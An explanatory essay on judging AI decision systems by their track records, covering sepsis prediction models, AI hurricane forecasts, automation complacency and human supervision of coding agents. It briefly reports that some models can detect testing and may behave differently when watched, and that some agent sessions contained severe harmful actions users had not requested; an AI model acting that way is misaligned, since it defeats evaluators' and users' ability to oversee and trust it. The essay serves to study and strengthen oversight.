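# Trusting an AI decision system because of its track record, and detecting the errors a good record can hide

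## What a track record is and the ways it can mislead

A track record is the history of a system's outputs compared with what later turned out to be true. For an AI system that scores loan applicants, this is a few years of scores compared with who repaid, and for one that warns of illness, it is a season of warnings compared with what happened to the patients. People and institutions use such records to decide whether they can act on the next output without checking it. They more or less have to, since a hospital that re-examined every patient its model had not flagged would gain little from the model. But a record covers past cases, scored in one particular way, and it can stay good while the system's errors on today's cases grow.

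Researchers who study automation distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on an output without checking it independently. Nurses trust a warning model when they think well of it, and rely on it when they skip an extra look at a patient because it gave no alert. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots for health questions, takes this distinction from Lee and See. It also cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how far people relied on AI systems, but not how far they trusted them. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust therefore doesn't learn much about how often they check the model's outputs.

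Reliability is how often the system is right on the cases it meets. It is separate from how people use the system, so watching them will not reveal it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that when a person's decision matches the AI's suggestion, the two may simply have agreed, and they can agree on a wrong answer. Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is on the cases they face. People can rely on a system too little as well as too much. For example, patients can die because a hospital ward ignores a good model.

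Results from before a system goes into use provide only a limited track record. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns that testing a model on held-back data from the same source almost always overstates how well it will do in practice, and that success at one outside hospital does not guarantee success at another. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, says of AI generally that developers run most pre-release tests in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use. It adds that some models can detect when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently during tests.

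### The hospital example

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 would deteriorate without treatment. A model computes a risk score from each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts the staff when the score passes a threshold. It alerts them to 2,000 patients, including 800 of the 1,000 who would deteriorate.

| | Would deteriorate untreated | Would not | Total |
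|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| No alert | 200 | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The columns give sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients who get an alert, is 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Specificity, the share of other patients who rightly get none, is 7,800 of 9,000, or about 87%. A nurse at the bedside knows whether there was an alert and wants to know what that means, and the rows give this information. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is 800 of 2,000, or 40%. Negative predictive value, the share of non-alerts that are right, is 7,800 of 8,000, or 97.5%.

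The 97.5% negative predictive value sounds the most impressive but should probably count least in the model's favor. Nine in ten patients would have been fine anyway, so a model that never alerted would have a negative predictive value of 90%. Plain accuracy is a worse guide. The model is right for 8,600 patients, or 86%, whereas one that never alerted would be right for 90%.

All of these figures change when the hospital moves the threshold, but AUC (area under the curve) does not. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The Epic Sepsis Model is a real commercial product that hundreds of US hospitals installed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that outside testers measured its AUC at 0.63 at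 one large academic center. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all hospitalizations. The invented model has a similar alert rate, 20%, but misses only a fifth of its cases, so someone who only counted alerts could hardly tell the two models apart.

A model can rank patients well by risk and still misstate how high each patient's risk is. A prediction is calibrated when its stated probability matches the observed frequency, so of the patients given a 20% risk, 20 in 100 deteriorate. (Trust calibration is a separate concept that concerns people's behaviour.) If a software error halved every risk the model reported, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 20% risk would appear on the screen at 10%. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, warns that a model can separate high-risk from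 low-risk patients reasonably well while misstating the risk.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center give each area of disturbed weather a percentage chance of becoming a tropical cyclone. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 with what formed. The two-day probabilities matched the outcomes fairly well, but when forecasters gave a seven-day chance of 10% to 30%, cyclones formed more often than that.

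### Three ways a good record misleads

A good record can mislead when the cases have changed, the scoring is faulty or incomplete, or the system has altered the outcomes it is scored on.

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is now used on. If x is the patient data given to the model and y is whether the patient deteriorates, the main types of shift differ in which part of the relation between x and y changes.

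- Covariate shift: the mix of x changes, while a given x implies the same risk as before. The hospital opens a ward for patients over 80. An 85-year-old with certain readings is in no more danger than last year, but there are many more 85-year-olds, and the model may never have been much good on them.
- Label shift: y becomes more or less common, while patients with each outcome look the way they always did. Better infection control halves the number who would deteriorate, from 1,000 to 500.
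- Concept drift: the same x comes to imply a different y. Surgeons adopt a drug that harmlessly speeds up the heart, and a fast pulse that used to signal danger now often signals the drug.

In the label-shift case, the model gets no worse, but its positive predictive value drops from 40% to 24% because the hospital improved. Sensitivity stays at 80%, so the model catches 400 of the 500 patients who have the condition. Specificity stays at about 87%, so it raises roughly 1,267 false alarms among the other 9,500 patients. Nurses used to get three false alarms for every two real ones, and now they get more than three for each real one.

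Terminology in this area is loose. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use "concept drift" for any change over time in the process that generates the data, and "concept shift" only for a change in the link between inputs and outcome. They also distinguish shifts with an outside cause, such as an ageing population, from shifts caused by the system's own deployment.

Distribution shifts are seldom easy to identify in practice. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the Epic model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as one possible explanation, since COVID-19 had changed the case mix. The nurses' reports are equally consistent with the paper's other possible explanation, that many of the alerts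 were correct but more than the staff could handle, since more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in that first wave went to intensive care or died.

Slow change is harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Out of 100 consecutive admissions, about 11 with sepsis, the old model missed one more septic patient and raised seven more false alarms than its earlier results implied. One extra miss in 11 septic patients is a serious loss, but a small unit could go months without noticing it.

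Faulty scoring can make a track record misleading even when the patients haven't changed. Suppose the invented hospital reviews only the patients who set off an alert. Its log will list 2,000 alerts, 800 of them correct, whether the model missed 200 patients or 600, because nobody follows up the 8,000 patients who didn't set one off.

The remaining problem is performativity, which occurs when people act on a prediction and thereby change the outcome it predicted. If staff treat a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, the log records a false alarm, even if the alert was correct. With a model that predicts survival, the distortion can instead make the system look more accurate than it is. Fybish and Susnjak describe clinicians withdrawing life-saving treatment after a prediction of death, which then comes true. For this reason, the hospital example counts patients who *would* deteriorate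 untreated, but no log contains that number once staff act on the alerts.

A long run of success also tends to reduce the checking that would expose any of this, an effect known as automation complacency.

### Hurricane forecasts, a record that deserves more weight

Some AI systems have track records that avoid most of these problems. In 2025 the National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting, including one from Google DeepMind, and its scoring rules are strict. Every six hours, its forecasters predict each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, staff compare these forecasts with the "best track", which the center derives from all available data after the storm. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. If forecasters issue a special advisory halfway through a cycle, the original forecast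 still counts. Cangialosi and colleagues compare models on an identical set of forecasts, so a model's score can't benefit from missing forecasts for difficult storms.

They also correct for luck. Alongside the real forecasts they score a deliberately crude one that knows only past storm behaviour and the present storm's motion. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast beats that baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

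In the Atlantic in 2025, the official three-day forecasts missed by 85.2 nautical miles on average and the baseline missed by 293.6, a skill of 71%. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts set accuracy records that year at every lead time from one to five days, but the baseline's errors were also 5% to 15% smaller than usual at most lead times. Some of the improvement therefore came from easier storms. Few hospitals or banks have a comparable baseline for checking whether their cases have become easier.

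On these rules DeepMind's model did well in its first season. The figures are average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
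| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The model did better still in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through 6 September the model's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, but its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) uses preliminary data to show that the model was still ahead on track across all storms in both the Atlantic and the Pacific by mid-October, after Hurricane Isaias had struck Florida. A test on past storms agrees with these live results. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) found that on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

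This record deserves more weight than a hospital model's because the outcome is known within five days and is recorded for every storm, including the ones the model got wrong. A forecast also doesn't change a hurricane's course, which fits Fybish and Susnjak's remark that feedback loops are less prevalent in weather prediction. Forecasts do change who evacuates, however, so a record scored on deaths or damage would not be independent of the forecasts in this way.

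The official forecasts are not fully independent of DeepMind's model, though. In 2026 the center added the model to some of the blended forecasts its staff consult, an official told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). If anything, this should narrow the gap, since the official forecast now gains some accuracy from the model.

Even here, new cases may differ from those in the record. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counted ten named storms and a single hurricane in the Atlantic in 2026, a very strong El Niño year, while Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reported 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters issue dozens of forecasts for a long-lived storm, and those forecasts tend to be right or wrong together, so the record provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. In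 the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, who then held that post at the National Hurricane Center, cautioned against judging a new model by how it does on any one storm. The record also doesn't carry over to other AI models. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still outperform AI for extreme weather forecasts* reported that three older AI models did worse than a leading physics-based model on the extreme weather of 2020.

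The record does not carry over to other quantities either. The European Centre's AI model appeared to forecast storm tracks well in 2025, but Lowry reports that its forecasts of storm strength were less accurate than the historical average. Average error also doesn't show how steady the forecasts are. DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors of any forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts jumped erratically, which is a problem for an official deciding whether to order an evacuation. The record is a good reason to rely on the model for a storm's track, but a weaker one to rely on it for anything else.

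Most systems that people are asked to rely on have a less favourable record than this. Judging such a system starts with examining what the record measured and left out, calculating how much the remaining evidence proves, and tracing how far the system shaped its own results. It then requires monitoring that still works when the system influences outcomes, ways to keep people able to notice errors, and a plan for who does what when an alarm sounds.

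## Why a good record leads people and institutions to stop checking

The drop in checking known as automation complacency often begins with a sensible calculation. A check is worth making when

p × d × h > c

Checking an output is worthwhile when pdh > c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, h is the harm this would prevent, and c is the value of the time and other resources the check uses, in the same units as the harm. Each correct output gives people a reason to lower their estimate of p, while c stays the same. After a long enough run of correct outputs, their estimate of pdh falls below c, and a conscientious person with other work to do stops checking.

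In the hospital example, the model gives no alert for 8,000 patients, and 200 of them would deteriorate untreated, so p is 2.5%. If an extra look takes a nurse ten minutes and always reveals the problem, nurses spend 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, to find each missed patient. That may be worth it to prevent a death, or nurses may do more good by spending those hours on the patients who did set off an alert.

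Staff who judge the model by the number of errors they find can mistake less checking for better accuracy. Suppose nurses at first recheck a random 800 of the 8,000 patients without an alert and find about 20 the model missed. The next year they feel reassured, recheck only 80, and find about two. The model is as good as before, but the list of known misses is a tenth as long. Even if the model had missed twice as many patients, 80 checks would find only about four, which still looks like a big improvement on 20. Staff who take the shorter list as evidence of accuracy will check even less the year after. Some misses come to light anyway because a patient who collapses gets noticed, but the ward may record the emergency without connecting it to the missing alert.

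If nurses choose the patients at random, dividing the errors found by the checks made gives the correct error rate, 2.5% in both years. But the estimate is rough with so few checks. At a true rate of 2.5%, 80 checks would find no errors about 13% of the time.

Cutting back on checks is reasonable when checking takes a lot of effort and past cases are representative of future ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on AI that writes software, points out that reading every changed part of a program and running the relevant tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve". Even a conscientious reviewer has reason to skim when the harm from a missed defect seems distant.

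Skipping checks stops being reasonable when the estimate of p is out of date or too coarse. A nurse's estimate comes from earlier patients, so it stays low even if errors become more common after the hospital opens a ward for people over 80. An average can also hide a group in which errors are common. The 2.5% could consist of a 15% error rate among 860 patients and a 1% rate among everyone else. Finding a missed patient would take about an hour of checking in the small group and nearly 17 hours in the large one, but a nurse who knows only the average will stop checking both. The harm from a miss also usually falls on someone other than the person who saved ten minutes by not checking.

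*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. For example, suppose each check takes a dollar's worth of a supervisor's effort and the supervisor earns a bonus for each error found. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a $20 bonus is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If 0.5% are wrong, the bonus has to be $200. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so supervisors may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

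### The flight-simulator experiments

People also miss errors without deciding to stop checking. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, and measured how well people noticed its failures. Reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

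After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. This doesn't quite fit the calculation above, because some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, which should have given people good reason to keep checking. The steadiness itself seems to have made people less attentive.

The effect vanished when monitoring was the only task, and people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. A nurse with a medication round and eight patients is in much the same position as the participants who also had to steer, so a hospital can't assume its staff will notice the model's misses just because a dedicated observer would.

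The simulator finding came from only forty people, but later research supports it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency in both experts and novices, typically when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Simple practice did not overcome it. They also reviewed automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for other evidence. It produces errors of omission, where people fail to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, where they act on a warning that is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reader does not guarantee that errors will be caught.

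These errors can be very common when the aid fails. According to *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), operators with very reliable but imperfect aids did worse in experiments than operators with no aid. The aided operators missed 55% of events that the automation failed to flag, and followed its incorrect directions nearly every time.

### How accuracy changes reliance

If people learned efficiently from a system's successes and failures, a few errors would correct their complacency. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on science and logic, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular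 answer. The chatbot argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every student.

Students whose chatbot had been right on all four earlier questions adopted its fifth answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Roughly 40% would be expected by chance. The good record clearly did not protect students from wrong answers, since those whose chatbot had a perfect record adopted a false fifth answer in 23 of 24 cases. These figures are probably higher than they would be for most questions, because the researchers chose a fifth question on which the student was unsure.

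In other experiments, the researchers withheld the correct answers, and the chatbot's record no longer made people more willing to believe it. The table gives Jones and colleagues' overall figures for how often people adopted the chatbot's answer.

| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

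Staff at a hospital or bank learn the correct answers by checking. If they stop checking, they move from the top row to the bottom row, where their reliance on the system no longer depends on whether it is any good.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to be high from the first conversation and to fall only when people saw errors. In the first experiment, acceptance of the always-right chatbot rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations, and acceptance of the always-wrong one fell from 56% to 35%. In another experiment, people accepted advice from AI advisers more often than from human ones (83% against 65%), and a record of being right helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. People may therefore trust an AI system before it has any track record.

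A record on one task also affects how much people rely on an AI for other tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the tasks were unrelated. Relying on a hurricane model's forecasts of storm strength because its forecasts of storm tracks are good is the same mistake.

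Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. If the correct revision was from 90% to 80%, a typical participant would have gone down to about 85%. Updating slowly partly protects people from reading too much into a short lucky run, but it also means they keep relying on a system for a while after it gets worse.

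Telling users how accurate a system is also affects how much they trust it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves substantially influenced trust, while the confidence score attached to each prediction had very little influence. The paper also describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which trust grew with use when a system was at least 70% accurate and shrank when it was less accurate. Trust can therefore grow even when a system is wrong in three cases out of ten, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

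People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the formula Nizri and colleagues used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. In experiments with rain forecasts and predictions of loan repayment, the researchers adjusted calibrated predictions to compensate for this. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely, but their ratings of trust in the model barely differed. So even when a model's probabilities are accurate, users can act as if they were different.

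### People who abandon a system after seeing it err

A well-known finding called algorithm aversion seems to contradict all this. People tend to stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is better than the alternative. The usual reference is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Biswas and colleagues describe research in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. They also cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

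Correcting a system's errors can reduce trust in a similar way. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed the output of a simulated system that located objects in images. Those who redrew the system's boxes around the objects thought it less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked each result as right or wrong. Everyone thought the system was getting worse, though its accuracy was constant. When the researchers repeated the experiment with text classification, where the corrections were partly a matter of opinion, everyone thought the system was getting better, though its accuracy was again constant. Measuring a system's accuracy over time is apparently more reliable than relying on users' impressions of whether it has changed.

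People also trust human experts less after seeing them make a mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, and in some versions an AI assistant caught the adviser's mistake. The mistake lowered trust in the adviser even though every final schedule was correct. Catching the mistake did not raise trust in the AI.

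Complacency and aversion can coexist because people respond to the errors they see. A hospital could abandon a useful model over a few embarrassing false alarms and keep a worse one because nobody connects its misses to it. This doesn't reconcile all the findings. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment reacted too little to evidence, whereas people in the research on aversion react too much. And in the first chatbot experiment, most students still accepted a chatbot's fifth answer even though they knew its previous four had been wrong. The studies agree that people can rely on a system far more or far less than its reliability warrants.

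### Complacency or selective supervision of coding agents

Most of these experiments last an hour or two. Data on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, cover hundreds of sessions by the same person. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced people.

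The data could mean that people became complacent and stopped looking because the agent kept getting things right. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that supervision became more selective, with experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs redirecting. The news site The Decoder was more skeptical, summarizing the same data as showing that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

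The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that users are paying attention than it seems. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Without those prompts, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent, so interruptions could rise even if users were watching less closely. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

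Some of the extra auto-approval by people with many sessions may be justified if they tend to be more skilled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that an expert's instruction set off about 12 actions by the agent, against five for a novice's. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or above. But a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and Anthropic could not observe what happened to the code afterwards. One sign of success was that the code passed its tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers supervising agents tend to assume that code that passes its tests is correct, so the measure may miss the same errors that they do.

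Interviews suggest that the same person can check an AI's work selectively and also approve some of it without looking. People interviewed in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, but some also described approving commands without examining them. One began verifying more carefully only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

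To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know where the agent's errors were, including the ones nobody caught. They could find out by planting errors or by auditing a random sample of approved actions. If experienced users are supervising selectively, they should catch at least as large a share of the serious errors as new users do, and their interruptions should cluster on the turns where the agent has gone wrong. If they are complacent, the share they catch should fall with experience.

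Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to this. The company was arguing for its own product, auto mode, in which an automated check takes over most approvals. Its usage data show that users were somewhat selective, approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most individual commands are routine, so it makes sense to look harder at the plan if the agent then follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* found that experienced developers tend to assume it will, treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

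Anthropic also planted errors in a coding study, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is hard to explain as good judgement about where to look, and it fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. But the testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The study also compared early and late prompts within a session, not new and experienced users. Its results make complacency the better explanation for how people handle routine prompts, but they do not show whether experienced users are good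 at choosing when to interrupt.

### When an institution stops checking

A hospital that has reorganised around the model will find it harder to resume checking than a single nurse, who can start again on the next shift. Suppose the hospital in the example cuts its staff to the number needed to respond to 2,000 alerts. Checking a tenth of the other 8,000 patients would then add 800 checks, with nobody on shift to make them. Suppose the hospital also requires a written reason from nurses who override the model, but not from those who follow it. Nurses who are unsure will tend to follow it, and managers may mistake the high rate of agreement for accuracy.

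Software companies are already changing their procedures in this direction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report that a system at the payments company Stripe proposes more than 1,300 code changes a week, all subject to human review. It notes that this number doesn't show how thorough the reviews are or whether they ever change the outcome. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely, and Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

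These changes may well be improvements, since the human testers caught so few dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users in the two groups may have differed, though. But people who start on auto mode get little practice at reading commands, which matters if the automated check later gets worse.

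An institution can also use a system's good record to justify giving it more work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. If the agency used to wrongly approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it now wrongly approves 30 out of 3,000. Its error rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, but it approves 50% more harmful applications.

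Lost skills make the decline in checking hard to reverse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automation weakens operators' skills through disuse and leaves them to monitor passively, which people do poorly. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* summarises her conclusion that the need for skilled human judgement grows as systems become more automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over the junior work, fewer people will later be able to check it.

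An institution that runs short of capable reviewers may use a second AI system to check the first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that if the two systems fail in the same ways, the share of work that counts as verified can hold steady while its true quality falls. By then, the institution may have few people left who could detect the decline.

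## Checking what the record measured

Once staff stop checking a system's outputs, its past record may be the only evidence they have about it. An auditor can assess that evidence by asking who supplied the true answers, what people already knew when the system made its predictions, which cases the record leaves out, which version of the system produced it, and under what conditions. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because researchers have scored it in several ways and obtained very different results.

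### Who supplied the true answers

Before anyone can score a sepsis prediction model, someone has to decide which patients had sepsis. Epic, the medical-records company that sells one such model, originally reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

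In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had counted patients as septic if their hospital billed for sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. If clinicians never recognised a patient's sepsis, the model probably wouldn't be penalised for missing it too. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the ones US health agencies use. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he didn't think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

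Official definitions of sepsis also differ. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians its scores, then compared those scores with three definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
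| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A salesperson could honestly quote any of these AUCs. The highest is for SEP-1, which counts fewer patients as septic than Sepsis-3 does, but only 7% of alerts were right under SEP-1, compared with about 11% under Sepsis-3.

A definition can also set the start of an illness too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A warning four hours before the patient met that definition would count as early in the record, but it would come three hours after these clinicians would typically have wanted to start treatment.

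Sometimes a record measures a substitute for what people care about. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, but Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, in large part because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, and a record of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this error.

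### When the prediction was made

An early-warning model is useful only if it warns staff of something they don't already know. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the original Epic model did this, using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The study treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis, and scored the model with three different cutoffs.

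| Predictions scored | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last cutoff, the model ranked patients no better than a coin toss.

Part of the reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders them. The model recalculates its score every 20 minutes, so at 2:20 it raises the patient's risk because of the order. At 2:55 the patient meets the definition of sepsis. The log shows a warning 35 minutes ahead, but the doctor had already suspected sepsis for 20 minutes by then. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer, here the doctor's own judgement, has leaked into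 the inputs. The timing in the example is realistic, since the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the definition. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had begun to act before that point.

Leakage explains only part of the drop. An earlier cutoff also gives the model less data. The median septic patient had 22 clinical orders on file when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patient met the definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two cutoffs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison is fair, leakage explains roughly 0.06 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, and the other 0.09 comes from predicting earlier with less data. Removing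 the antibiotics from the inputs would still have left the developer with a poor early-warning model.

The 2021 validation also measured what the model added. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, but only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the model might have sped up.

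Those 183 patients are 7% of everyone with sepsis. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) misreport this figure in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, writing that the model identified only 7% of sepsis cases, when it flagged 33%. They also use the study to illustrate a decline over time, which a single validation covering less than a year can't establish. An auditor should check the original study before relying on someone else's summary of a record, whether or not the summary is favorable.

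To look for leakage in another system, an auditor can list its inputs and mark those that exist only because a person already suspected something. In a fraud detector, one such input might be a note that an employee had frozen the account. The auditor can then rescore the system using only predictions it made before those entries were recorded.

### Which cases were left out

Some records openly leave out cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. This removed between 10% and 30% of the septic patients, depending on the site. The researchers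 then set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining septic patients. At the site with the most exclusions, it therefore caught only about 42% of all septic patients. The lower figure is a harsh measure of the model, because it had little chance of catching the excluded patients, but it is the better guide for a hospital estimating how many cases its staff must find without the model's help.

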